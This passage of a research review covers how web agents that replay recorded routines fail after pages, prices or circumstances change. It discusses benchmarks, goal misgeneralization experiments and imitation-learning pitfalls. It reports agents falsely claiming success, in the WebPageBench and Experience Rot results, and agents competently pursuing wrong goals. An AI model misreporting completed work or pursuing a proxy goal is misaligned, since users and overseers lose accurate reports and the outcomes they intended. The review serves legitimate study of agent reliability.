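| New site | 41.3 | 41.8 | 17.8 | 41.2 | 35.5 |
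| New site, altered code and styling | 37.7 | 33.2 | 13.9 | 32.7 | 29.4 |
| New site, overlay | 16.9 | 15.8 | 9.7 | 19.1 | 15.4 |

Chen and colleagues report that, across old and new sites combined, success fell from 40.97% to 35.23% with altered code and styling, and to 18.69% with an overlay. The share of skill calls that failed rose from 9.83% to 16.70% and 27.60%, respectively. Because the 40.97% baseline includes the new sites, it doesn't show how much the redesign itself reduced success, which was about 11 percentage points according to the table.

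The overlay did the most damage in SkillShift-Bench, although added or removed pop-ups caused only 5% of the test breakages in Hammoudi's study. Hammoudi counted how often each change broke a test as real applications evolved, while SkillShift-Bench put an overlay into every run of its overlay condition. Overlays may therefore be rare but still stop most agents that encounter them.

The fall in success is weaker evidence about skills than it seems. Agents using ASI called a skill only 0.16 times per task on average, and those using WALT 0.09 times, so they did most of the work with ordinary clicks and typing. The comparison also doesn't include an agent working without skills. Much of the decline may therefore reflect how well these models browse unfamiliar or obstructed pages. Some of the skill failure rates are also based on very few calls, so Chen and colleagues treat the rates as supplementary.

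The researchers examined Magento tasks that ASI, running on GPT-5 mini, solved in the reference condition but failed after a shift. The agent used up all its allowed steps in 9 of 10 failed runs with altered code and styling, and in 26 of 29 with an overlay. A user would notice that the agent was stuck in those runs. After the redesign, it ran out of steps in only 6 of 13 failed runs. The other 7 ended early, on a wrong route or with an out-of-date answer.

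In one of these tasks, the agent had to add up the payments for the last five completed orders. On the old site, it opened the list of orders and gave the correct total in five steps. On the new site, it reported an old figure in one step, without looking for the list in its new place. Thirteen runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that a redesign is more likely than an obstruction to cause a silent failure.

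The failures were more obvious when an overlay obstructed the page. In a task to find the reviews that mention "decent", the overlay blocked the agent's clicks. The agent detected a problem and asked whether it could proceed, but it never closed the overlay and ended without an answer.

### Choosing an action that the page allows

Chen and colleagues also tried to make old skills work better without changing them. They start from an idealized model in which an agent balances what its skills recommend against what has worked recently:

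π(*a*) ∝ π₀(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/α)

Here π(*a*) is the probability of taking action *a*, π₀(*a*) is the probability that the skill library and the underlying agent would give it, and *Q*(*a*) is the reward the agent expects from it based on recent experience. The number α sets how closely the agent keeps to its old preferences.

Suppose an overlay covers the coffee shop's page. The skill assigns a probability of 0.9 to clicking "Add to basket" and 0.1 to closing the overlay, but the agent values these actions at 0 and 1 respectively, based on recent experience. The agent closes the overlay 23% of the time with α = 1 and 76% of the time with α = 0.3.

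For this model, the researchers prove a limit on how much an agent loses by having to adapt, compared with a policy that is optimal for each run under the same balance. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the total loss over *K* runs grows no faster than *K*^(2/3) × (*V* + 1)^(1/3), where *V* measures the total change in the environment. If *V* stays the same while the number of runs grows eightfold, the bound on total loss grows fourfold, so the bound on average loss per run halves. The result requires a finite set of situations and advance knowledge of *V*, which nobody has for a real website.

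The practical method uses the same idea but doesn't compute these quantities. At each step, the agent proposes two actions, which may be skill calls or ordinary browser actions. Software then checks whether each action's target is present, visible, enabled and unobstructed on the current page, and scores each action for readiness, relevance and risk. The language model uses these results to compare the two actions and pick one. An action with a doubtful target gets a lower score but can still be chosen, because the agent may only need to scroll down to reach the target.

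With ASI's skills and GPT-5 mini, this reranking raised average success from 37.90% to 41.26%. It helped most on old sites with an overlay, where success rose from 26.68% to 33.23%. On new sites with no other disturbance, success rose only from 42.83% to 43.32%, so for ASI it recovered almost none of the success lost to the redesign. It helped AWM's written workflows more on the new Magento site, where success rose from 49.11% to 57.02%.

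A further test on Magento removed parts of the method:

| Version of the method | Success |
|---|---|
| Take the agent's own first proposal | 32.73% |
| Let the model compare two proposals, without page checks | 37.04% |
| Take the proposal with the best score from the page checks | 27.93% |
| Choose at random between the two checked proposals | 8.09% |
| Full method | 39.18% |

Chen and colleagues' version without page checks still made an extra model call at each step and achieved about two-thirds of the total gain, so most of the benefit came from having the model reconsider its proposal, and a smaller part from evidence about the page. They take the poor result of the random choice as proof that the gain doesn't come from the extra call, but the random version made no such call, so its result can't show this. The page checks also did harm when their score alone decided, much as a self-healing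 locator can when it takes the best match.

Relearning the skills on the new Magento site gave slightly lower scores than reusing the old ones, both with altered code and styling (35.09% versus 36.84%) and with an overlay (14.91% versus 16.67%). The researchers conclude that an agent that relearns its skills still needs to adapt during a run. That seems right for the overlay, since no stored skill could account for it in advance. But they didn't report how relearned skills performed on the new site without a further disturbance, where relearning should help most.

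### Older designs and different controls

A redesign can affect agents differently depending on how they perceive the page. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tests agents on 231 goals across an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop. Each site has six versions that imitate web design from different periods, while the goals and data stay the same. One early version puts the search box at the bottom of the page, and a modern version of the shop shows pop-up advertisements.

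People completed 97.1% of the tasks. Given a text outline of the page's elements, Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small model that reads text and images, completed 19.4% to 27.5%, depending on the version. Given screenshots with the elements marked, it completed 2.6% to 21.4%. Ishmam and Marino suggest that a site's appearance changes more between periods than its underlying code. If so, a routine that relies on images may degrade faster than one that relies on text, at least with models of this size.

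They also trained a text model, Qwen-3 4B, on successful runs from particular versions. The table shows the percentage of tasks it then completed on each one:

| Training | Version 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on these sites | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 only | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

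Training on version 1 alone raised the model's success rate on that version by one percentage point and cut its success on version 5 by about half. Training on five versions improved its results on all five and on version 6, which it had not seen. The comparison with recorded routines is loose, because recording a routine doesn't change a model's weights as training does, but the results fit the lesson from SMARTedit that varied examples matter more than many similar ones.

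The training runs came from written plans. People refined a plan for each task on a single version, leaving out details specific to that version, and a teacher agent then followed the plans on all the versions. It succeeded in 757 of 768 training tasks. This suggests a routine stored as goals and checkpoints can still work after a redesign that would break a list of clicks. However, the success rate doesn't show how well ordinary replay would work, because the teacher also received the desired outcome of each task.

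A whole redesign changes many things at once, so it can't show which change caused a failure. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) isolates individual changes using 65 original tasks and 87 variants on six mock Russian-language sites, including a hotel search and a train ticket office. In 82 of the variants, the only difference from the original is one control or the color theme. For example, the agent may have to type a departure date that it could pick from a calendar in the original task. The request and the conditions for success stay the same.

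This design could show which controls agents can't handle, but the published results combine originals and variants, so the effect of any single change can't yet be isolated. The results do show how often agents wrongly report success. The sites log what happens, such as which item went into the basket, and the benchmark checks this log against the task's conditions. When GPT-5.6-luna ran in the agent software OpenManus, it reported finishing all 152 tasks, but according to the log it had finished only 59%. In different software, OpenHands, the same model reported finishing 63.8% and had finished 62.5%. Whether an agent reports success may therefore depend more on the software around the model than on whether it completed the task.

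The best result, 82.2%, came from Gemini-3.8-flash, which is newer than the models in SkillShift-Bench (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) and much larger than those in TimeWarp (4 to 12 billion parameters). None of the three benchmarks tested the strongest models of late 2026, which probably cope better with redesigned pages. It is harder to say how much better, because success on familiar pages doesn't reliably predict success on redesigned ones. For example, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 performed similarly on SkillShift-Bench's old sites (46.3% and 45.1%), but on the new sites with an overlay, GPT-5 mini completed 20.2% of the tasks and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 9.9%.

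### When the goal always stays valid

All three benchmarks define success as completing the task, so they don't test whether an agent should still run a routine after the page changes. Better models won't remove this limit. Chen and colleagues kept the goal, the relevant items, the necessary functions and the scoring the same in every condition, and they checked by hand that each task still had a solution. TimeWarp and WebPageBench also hold their tasks fixed. Researchers can therefore attribute a drop in success to the interface, but continuing is always correct. An agent that stops because the situation looks different gets no credit for caution.

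The overlay in SkillShift-Bench only blocks the page, so the original task is still valid once the agent dismisses it. The reranking method instructs the model to prefer actions that remove such blockers. On a real shop's page, the overlay might announce that "Add to basket" now starts a monthly subscription. An agent that closed it and resumed the recorded steps would be doing what the benchmark rewards, but it would sign the office up for unwanted deliveries.

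## What happens when prices, options or circumstances change

A routine can also go wrong when the page looks the same as it did in the demonstration. Every locator finds its target and every step succeeds, but the office gets coffee nobody wanted or pays a price nobody would have accepted. Either the routine kept something from the demonstration that it should have dropped, or it lacked something that mattered.

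### Four ways that working steps give a wrong result

A replayed routine can reuse a value that should have changed. Suppose a user records how they make a monthly sales report and types "June 1" and "June 30" into the date fields. If the system stores those dates as constants, a replay in August produces a complete, well-formatted report about June.

An agent that replays a demonstrated routine can also vary a value that should stay fixed. A user pays a supplier by copying the amount and the bank account number from an invoice. The user copied both values the same way, so the system makes both of them parameters. That is right for the amount, but if a fraudster sends next month's invoice with a different account number, the agent will pay the fraudster. A system that makes more values variable will reuse fewer outdated values but make more mistakes like this one.

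When the user picks from a list, the routine may copy the item's position or rank instead of the user's reason for choosing it. Suppose a user takes the second flight of the day, at 9:30, because the first, at 7:00, is too early. If the airline then adds a flight at 5:30, the 7:00 flight becomes the second, and a routine that stored "second flight" books it. Storing "second-cheapest flight" would be no safer, since that also depends on which other flights are on sale.

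Finally, the user may check a condition by eye, which leaves no action in the recording. Someone who handles refunds looks at each order to see whether the warehouse has received the returned goods, then clicks "Approve". The recording contains only the click, so the replay approves refunds even for customers who kept the goods. Better parameters and locators can't help, because the check was never recorded as an action. A model that studies the screenshots might guess that the words "Return received" mattered, but the same screen also shows the customer's address, payment method and order date, any of which the user might have been checking.

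### Why an agent that could adapt may still copy

Unlike a script, which can only repeat its steps, a language-model agent reads the page and could notice that June is over. Whether it acts on this depends partly on how strongly earlier runs influence it. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that store each task together with what they did. For each new task, the agent looks up the most similar stored tasks and uses them as examples.

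- EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about patients' health records. It worked through 2,392 tasks and looked up four earlier ones each time.
- AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds. It had 2,000 cases and looked up one.
- CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks from network traffic. It had 1,200 cases and looked up three.

Most of the experiments used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The more closely a new task resembled the stored ones, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern Xiong and colleagues call *experience-following*. The correlation doesn't prove that the agents were copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. A test with AgentDriver is more convincing. The researchers kept the same retrieved cases but replaced the agent's stored answers with correct ones, and its performance improved at once, so errors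 in the records had been affecting new decisions.

Those decisions then became records themselves, so an error could spread from one task to the next. How far it spread depended on which runs the agent was allowed to store:

| Which runs the agent adds to memory | EHRAgent, correct | AgentDriver, successful | CIC-IoT Agent, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the starting records | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
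| All | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Those that pass an automatic check | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Those close enough to the known answer | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

Two of the agents performed worse when they stored every run than when they stored none. The strict policy in the last row did best throughout, but it needs a known answer, which a user's routine rarely has. EHRAgent's automatic check was the agent's own signal that it had finished. This helped with health records, but an agent that replayed a routine and bought the wrong coffee would send the same signal. AgentDriver's automatic check used a language model as judge, and the agent performed worse than it did with its starting memory alone.

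Deleting bad records has the same weakness. Xiong and colleagues removed records that had repeatedly led to poor results. CIC-IoT Agent improved from 63.33% to 67.67% when they judged results by the known answers, but fell from 60.67% to 53.08% when they relied on the automatic check.

Experience-following is a particular risk for routines because the request hardly changes. "Order the usual coffee" has the same words every month, so last month's purchase is a perfect match even if the price has changed. In *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) likewise observe that outdated knowledge can remain highly relevant in meaning and often fails without obvious signs.

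### Later tests of copying

In *Experience Rot* (2026), Xu, Yin and colleagues changed the environment while holding the agent's experience constant. An agent completed one task with a calendar, a task list or a mail program, and then a similar one. Between the two tasks, the service sometimes changed a single detail without announcing it. For example, the calendar renamed its participants field from "attendees" to "guests". It still replied "accepted" to a request that used the old name, but saved the event with no participants.

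The test closest to a price change left the form of a value alone and changed its meaning. On a scale from 1 to 4, the highest priority might move from 1 to 4. The table shows how often six models succeeded, depending on whether they had an earlier task to go by and whether the documentation explained such values:

| Documentation | No earlier task | Earlier task, nothing changed | Earlier task, then a change |
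|---|---|---|---|
| Gives only the range of a value | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

Experience helped agents until the service changed, after which agents with experience did worse than agents without it. Even when the tool's current definition listed "guests", agents with the old experience succeeded only 49% of the time. At most 6% of runs with experience searched the documentation before acting, whether or not the experience was still valid. When the documentation was complete, the agent told the user that the task was done in 347 of 348 failed runs.

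Agents with more practice did worse after a change. They succeeded in 46% of cases after one earlier task and in 26% after ten. Storing the experience in notes or as a skill reduced the loss but didn't remove it. A notice that the service had been updated raised success only from 46% to 50%.

When agents looked at the saved result after using the old form, they corrected it in 94 of 97 runs. Checking worked because the saved event visibly differed from the request. An order for the usual brand at $31 would show no such difference. The six models, which included DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, are weaker than the best models of late 2026, and their results varied a good deal. Qwen3.8-Flash checked every result and recovered almost every time.

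An error in a written rule can return after someone deletes the rule. Suppose a skill contains the rule "take the first result". The agent follows it, and the log records a successful purchase of the first result. If a model later writes a new skill from that log, it may infer the same rule. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this *error reproduction*. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, they compared agents that stored full records of past runs with agents that stored only rules inferred from them. Three models completed 45.3%, 50.7% and 48.0% of new tasks with full records, and 37.3%, 38.3% and 45.3% with rules. Agents with rules still did better than agents with no memory. Error reproduction may not have caused the gap between records and rules, since rules also leave out useful detail.

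Repeatedly rewriting lessons can also make an agent less accurate. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that an agent whose model kept rewriting its lessons was 43.2% accurate, compared with 76.6% for one that kept the original records. The rewritten lessons were sometimes too general or too closely tied to a few cases.

Other results show that agents don't always copy. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, tested small models on household tasks in a text-based simulation. One model solved none of the hard tasks unaided. With records of four similar hard tasks it solved 62.84%, and with records of four easier, different ones it solved 7.11%. The mismatched records helped little but did no harm. After it was trained to use retrieved records, the same model could do better on a second attempt when shown only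 its failed first attempt, which it couldn't have done by copying that attempt. On a set of science tasks, however, seeing its failed attempts made it do worse.

Agents may also ignore their records. In *REM* (2026), coding agents referred to only about a quarter of the names in a full record of an earlier run, and about half of the names in a prose summary. Experience-following is therefore a strong tendency, but it has exceptions. It seems strongest when the new task looks like the old one, which is the case when an agent replays a routine.

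### How shopping agents respond to price and position

An agent that doesn't copy the old purchase has to choose for itself. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop to find out what agents buy when the user hasn't stated a preference. The agent saw eight products in two rows of four and was told to use its judgment about what would suit a typical person. For each of eight product types, such as toothpaste and office lamps, the researchers generated 500 pages with random changes to positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. Because these changes were random, they must be the cause of any consistent difference in the agent's choices.

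To separate the effects, Allouah and colleagues fitted a model with the same form as the noisily rational one, which turns a score for each product into the probability that the agent chooses it. For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row adds 1.22 to the score, a "Sponsored" label subtracts 0.14, and the price contributes −1.62 × ln(price). The table shows what happens to a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The rows for position and price are calculated here from the fitted scores:

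| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Move from the bottom row to the top | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Price rises from $14 to $31 | 3% | 3% | 2% |

All three agents would tend to abandon a brand whose price had more than doubled, although the experiment may not have tested price rises that large. They would also be somewhat less likely to choose the coffee if it were labelled as sponsored. But if the shop puts the sponsored coffee in the top row, the better position outweighs the label, by a wide margin for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 and narrowly for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

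*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 80,000 trials in which agents running on 17 models compared two similar products and put one in the basket. Thirteen of the models significantly favored the cheaper product, by 15 to 34 percentage points. When both products had the same rating, the effect of price grew to as much as 93 points. Thirty people who made the same choices favored the cheaper product by about 9 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

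The size of the price difference mattered less than one might expect. The effect was modest even when one product cost twice as much as the other, and Cherep and colleagues describe the response as nearly binary. An agent like this might treat a choice between $12 and $14 much like a choice between $12 and $31, while the office would probably care only about the larger difference.

A stated preference had a much larger effect. When the prompt described the user as being on a tight budget, price largely determined the choice. So if the model that writes a skill wrongly guesses that the user "prefers cheaper coffee" and includes that in the skill, the agent may give up the usual brand to save two dollars.

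The agents in both experiments followed written instructions and had no demonstration or earlier purchase to copy, so the results can't show how often a replaying agent would buy the $31 bag. Experience-following would make the agent more likely to buy the usual brand, while price sensitivity would make it less likely, and neither team measured which effect is stronger. The models are also more than a year old.

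The experiments show that when a skill leaves a choice open, the agent falls back on its own tendencies, which differ between models and can change with an update. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top one. After such an update, a skill containing only the instruction "buy good coffee" could lead to a different purchase even though neither the skill nor the shop had changed. Explicit instructions were more dependable. The newest models that Allouah and colleagues tested almost never failed to choose a named brand or stay within a budget, so a spending limit written into the skill should work.

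### The right routine on the wrong occasion

A routine can be correct in every detail and still run when it shouldn't. A colleague might ask the agent to "get coffee for Thursday's visitors", meaning flasks of hot coffee from a caterer, and the agent might run the routine that orders beans. Or the agent might keep ordering beans after the office has switched to a machine that takes only capsules.

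Few studies measure how often agents invoke a skill wrongly. Most research concerns the opposite mistake, failing to use a skill when the agent should. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), GPT-5.5 invoked skills in all 40 audits, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, running in the same software, never did. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for 20,400 trials with coding agents. Eight of its nine hypotheses concern whether the agent invokes the relevant skill, although the researchers will also record when it invokes an irrelevant one. The ninth, with 320 trials, concerns whether having a skill available changes how often an agent does something the user didn't ask for.

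*Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) comes closest to measuring how often agents misapply a skill. Agents misapplied or ignored a skill's guidance in 10.0% of cases, compared with 0.4% for agents that had stored workflows instead. Often the guidance was plausible, but the agent applied it mechanically, missed a condition or relied on assumptions that no longer held. The 10.0% also includes cases where agents ignored good advice, so the share in which they used a skill on the wrong occasion must be lower.

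Similar skills are easy to confuse. *Skill++* (2026) examined cases in which newly added skills displaced the one a request needed, such as a general charting toolkit displacing a guide to one charting program. Refining the skills cut these errors from 200 to 62. Giving clearer names to 81 skills whose names clashed increased the number of requests that got every skill they needed by 11, whereas adding a meaningless suffix reduced it by one. *SkillAxe* (2026) also checks that the phrases telling an agent when not to use a skill are distinct enough from those that should trigger it. "Not for catering or events" would be such an exclusion for the coffee routine.

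An agent can also apply a preference on the wrong occasion. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models memories of a user's private habits and then a professional task. In one scenario, the user liked to skim novels, and the agent chose a quick check instead of a thorough one before merging a large product catalog. With such memories, between 38% and 83% of the critical settings changed for the worse, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. These are worst cases, because the researchers had refined the scenarios to maximize the effect. One cause was that memory software often dropped the context and stored the habit as a general instruction. The same could happen with recorded routines. An agent that learned "picks the cheapest" from an order of paper clips could apply that rule when choosing a fire extinguisher.

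None of these studies measures how often agents keep running a routine after it is no longer needed. A scheduled routine starts on its date without the agent having to decide whether it still fits, so the office with the new capsule machine will keep receiving coffee beans.

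## What goal misgeneralization experiments show about copied behaviour

An agent that keeps ordering coffee beans for an office that now has a capsule machine carries out every step well, but nobody wants the beans anymore. Competent pursuit of the wrong result like this is called goal misgeneralization. Researchers have also produced it in agents that learn by trial and error, where they can control what the agent encounters in training and what changes afterwards.

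### Capable of the right goal but pursuing another

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define it for any learning system. Training selects one function out of many because it scores well on the training data. Another function may score just as well there and behave differently elsewhere. Goal misgeneralization occurs in a new setting when three conditions hold:

- the system has the capabilities it would need to achieve the intended goal there
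- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal

Shah and colleagues provisionally define a system as capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a different prompt or brief extra training, would get it to do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with the goal of doing a task if an observer can view it as doing that task well.

The first condition excludes failures of capability, in which the system breaks down. When the researchers turned one agent's input image upside down, it got stuck near the edge of its world and did nothing coherent. A stuck agent usually scores about zero, while one that competently pursues the wrong goal can keep losing points for as long as it runs.

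One of their examples involves no neural network and closely resembles a recorded routine. An assistant learns to book flights by studying the past bookings of a user, Alice. She wants to avoid stops above all, dislikes flying at night and prefers cheap flights. Her score for a flight is −1 × cost − 5 × stops − 3 for a night flight. The assistant searches for weights that reproduce her choices and happens to find +1 × cost − 5 × stops + 2 for a night flight. In the table, the first three flights are from the original example and the last two are invented.

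| Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Past list: non-stop, night, cost 7 | **−10** | **9** |
| Past list: one stop, night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| Past list: one stop, day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |
| New list: non-stop, day, cost 5 | **−5** | 5 |
| New list: non-stop, night, cost 9 | −12 | **11** |

On the past list, both sets of weights pick the same flight because it is the only one without a stop. On the new list, the assistant books an expensive night flight, which is worse by Alice's standards. It was capable of booking the right one, since changing its three weights would have been enough. If Alice had cared about the airline, which the assistant doesn't record, no setting of the weights would have helped, and the mistake would have been a failure of capability.

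### The coin, the cheese and the keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. The researchers used simple video games whose levels are generated by a program, so that an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few of them. The agents typically trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. They then played levels in which two things that had always occurred together in training no longer did.

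| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | the coin is always at the right-hand end | the coin is in a random place | ran to the end, usually past the coin |
| Maze, first version | the cheese is always in the upper right corner | the cheese is in a random place | went to the upper right corner |
| Maze, second version | the target is a yellow line | a yellow gem and a red line | chose the gem 89% of the time |
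| Keys and chests | twice as many chests as keys | twice as many keys as chests | collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In CoinRun, the agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies on the test levels, so its abilities had carried over. The reward was also correct throughout training. The agent got 10 points for the coin and nothing for reaching the end of the level, but the coin was always at the end in the training levels.

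In the second maze, the agent can't rely on position. It has to go by either color or shape, and training gave it no reason to prefer one. Its choice of the gem is a mistake only if the designer intended it to seek lines. Similarly, an agent copying a user who once clicked a yellow "Pay" button has to choose between color and label when the shop introduces a green "Pay" button and a yellow "Subscribe" button.

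In the game with keys and chests, the agent treated collecting keys as a goal in itself, although only opening chests earned a reward. Each chest took one key, and keys were scarce in training, so it made sense to collect every one. In the test, half of the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them. Occasionally it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

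### How many exceptions training needs

Langosco and colleagues then trained more CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly on some of the training levels. They counted agents that died or got stuck, which is a failure of capability, separately from agents that reached the end without the coin. Random placement on just 2% of the levels greatly reduced how often agents reached the end without the coin, and higher shares reduced it further. In the first maze, they instead placed the cheese anywhere within a region in the corner. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

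Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm. Their original agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible, so it was presumably hitting the coin by accident on its way to the end. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level later found coins wherever they were placed.

The 2% figure is not a general threshold. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three similar games and varied the share of training levels on which the intended and substitute goals required different behaviour. With standard training, agents pursued the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% in two games and 1% in the third.

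Rare exceptions have little effect on training because they barely change the agent's average score. Suppose an agent goes to the same corner on every level, scoring 1 when the cheese is there and 0 when it isn't. If the cheese is elsewhere on 1% of levels, the agent averages 0.99. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may produce this agent, even though it fails on every exception.

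Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose changing the training objective to *minimax regret*. An agent's *regret* on a level is the best achievable score minus the agent's own score. A second program searches for levels on which the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. The corner-seeking agent has a regret of 0 on ordinary levels and 1 on the exceptions, so the program selects more exceptions until the agent learns to look for the cheese. The researchers prove that an agent within a small margin of the minimax optimum stays within that margin of the best possible score under any mix of levels.

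Practical versions only approximate this. In the corner game, all of them worked when 1% of the levels were exceptions. The most flexible version worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was an exception, the lowest share tested, but only if software calculated the best achievable score for each level exactly. When it estimated that score from past attempts instead, it did worse than standard training in the game with keys, because high scores there were hard to reach by chance and this made the estimates misleading.

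A user's recording usually contains no exceptions. The remedy also depends on a reliable reward on the exceptional levels. A program could generate a page that lists the usual brand at $31, but only the user could judge whether the purchase was right.

### Following a partner who is wrong

The agents in the games above learned only by trial and error. Shah and colleagues also report an unplanned failure that involved demonstration directly. The agent, MEDAL-ADR, came from a project on *cultural transmission*, in which agents learn by watching others.

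The agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional world with obstacles and five colored spheres. In the tests, the world is 32 meters on a side. The agent has to visit the spheres in an order that is random for each episode and isn't given to it. It receives a positive reward for visiting a correct next sphere and a negative reward for visiting an incorrect one. Its input includes its past reward, so it can detect its mistakes.

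During training, the agent sometimes had a partner that knew the correct order for visiting the spheres, and the partner could disappear partway through an episode. The agent received no reward for following the partner, although part of its training involved predicting where the partner was. It learned to follow, to remember the order and to continue alone after the partner left. With an expert partner to watch, it usually visited the spheres in the correct order on its first attempt.

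For the test, Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that stayed present throughout and always went to an incorrect sphere next. The agent followed it around the obstacles from one wrong sphere to another, collecting a penalty at each. Over 100 episodes, it did far worse than an agent moving at random would have. The intended behaviour was to follow at first, notice the penalties and then search for the right order independently.

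During training, the partner always visited the spheres in the rewarded order, so following the partner and following the order required the same movements. The agent had no chance to learn that a penalty could be a reason to stop following. The MEDAL-ADR paper suggests training with a wider range of partners, so that the agent learns whom to copy.

The experiment is strong evidence that an agent can copy skillfully while receiving information at every step that counts against copying. It is weaker evidence that this agent could have done better, because the capabilities Shah and colleagues list for it include moving through the world and imitating another agent, but not finding the correct order by trial and error.

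A user who records a coffee order is like the expert, because the order was right on the day it was recorded. If the office later changes its coffee machine, replaying the recording produces the wrong order. The agent may even have evidence of the problem, such as an email asking who keeps ordering beans, and still follow the recorded steps.

### When more information makes an imitator worse

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is *behavioral cloning*, which trains a model to predict the demonstrator's action from what the demonstrator could see. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) shows that giving such a model more information in its observations can make it perform worse.

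"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" describes two models that learn to drive from the same recordings. One gets a view of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other gets only the road. The first model can predict braking well from the light alone. When it drives, it brakes only when the light is on, but the light stays off because nobody has braked. The second model has to learn when to brake from what is on the road, such as a pedestrian in front of the car.

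The researchers tested the idea in five simulated tasks, including the game Pong, by adding the demonstrator's previous action to what the imitator saw. Imitators with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it, or never caught up. In Pong, they predicted the demonstrator's moves better in recordings they hadn't trained on, but scored lower when they played.

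An earlier driving experiment by another team, in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, shows the same pattern. One imitator also received the car's recent path:

| Imitator | Prediction error on unseen recordings (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without it | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The counts of interventions and collisions varied a lot between runs, but the distances differed by almost a factor of two. Anyone who tested the models only on recordings would have picked the wrong one.

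As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues treat each set of features that might have caused the demonstrator's actions as a hypothesis. With *n* features there are 2^*n* sets, or 1,024 for ten features. They train one network that can act on any of these sets, then intervene to find the right set. They either ask the expert what to do in situations where the hypotheses disagree most, or let the network act on different sets and compare the rewards. A later paper, *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), focuses on imitators that repeat the previous action and corrects them without further interaction.

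Screen recordings can reveal the action a model is being trained to predict. Many buttons change color when the cursor passes over them, so a screenshot from just before a click shows the chosen button highlighted. A model that learns to click highlighted buttons will predict the recorded clicks perfectly but have nothing to click on a fresh page, where no button is highlighted yet. This is a good reason to replace such frames in training data, as UI-Mate did.

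A language model that reads one recording isn't trained on it, so it can't confuse cause and effect in quite this way. But a more detailed recording still contains more cues that happen to coincide with the user's choice.

### Errors that grow after the first mistake

An imitator can also learn the right rule almost perfectly and still fail on a long task. Ross and Bagnell (2010) analyzed why in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Ordinary machine learning relies on the cases a model is used on resembling its training cases. But an imitator's actions determine what it sees next, so one mistake can take it to a situation that no demonstration covered, where it is more likely to make another.

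If an imitator errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert visited, its total loss over a task of *T* steps can exceed the expert's by as much as *T*²ε, when the loss per step is at most 1. Suppose ε is 1% and every step from the first mistake onward is wrong. The imitator then makes about 2 wrong steps on average in a 20-step task and about 7 in a 40-step task. If it recovered immediately after each mistake, the averages would be 0.2 and 0.4.

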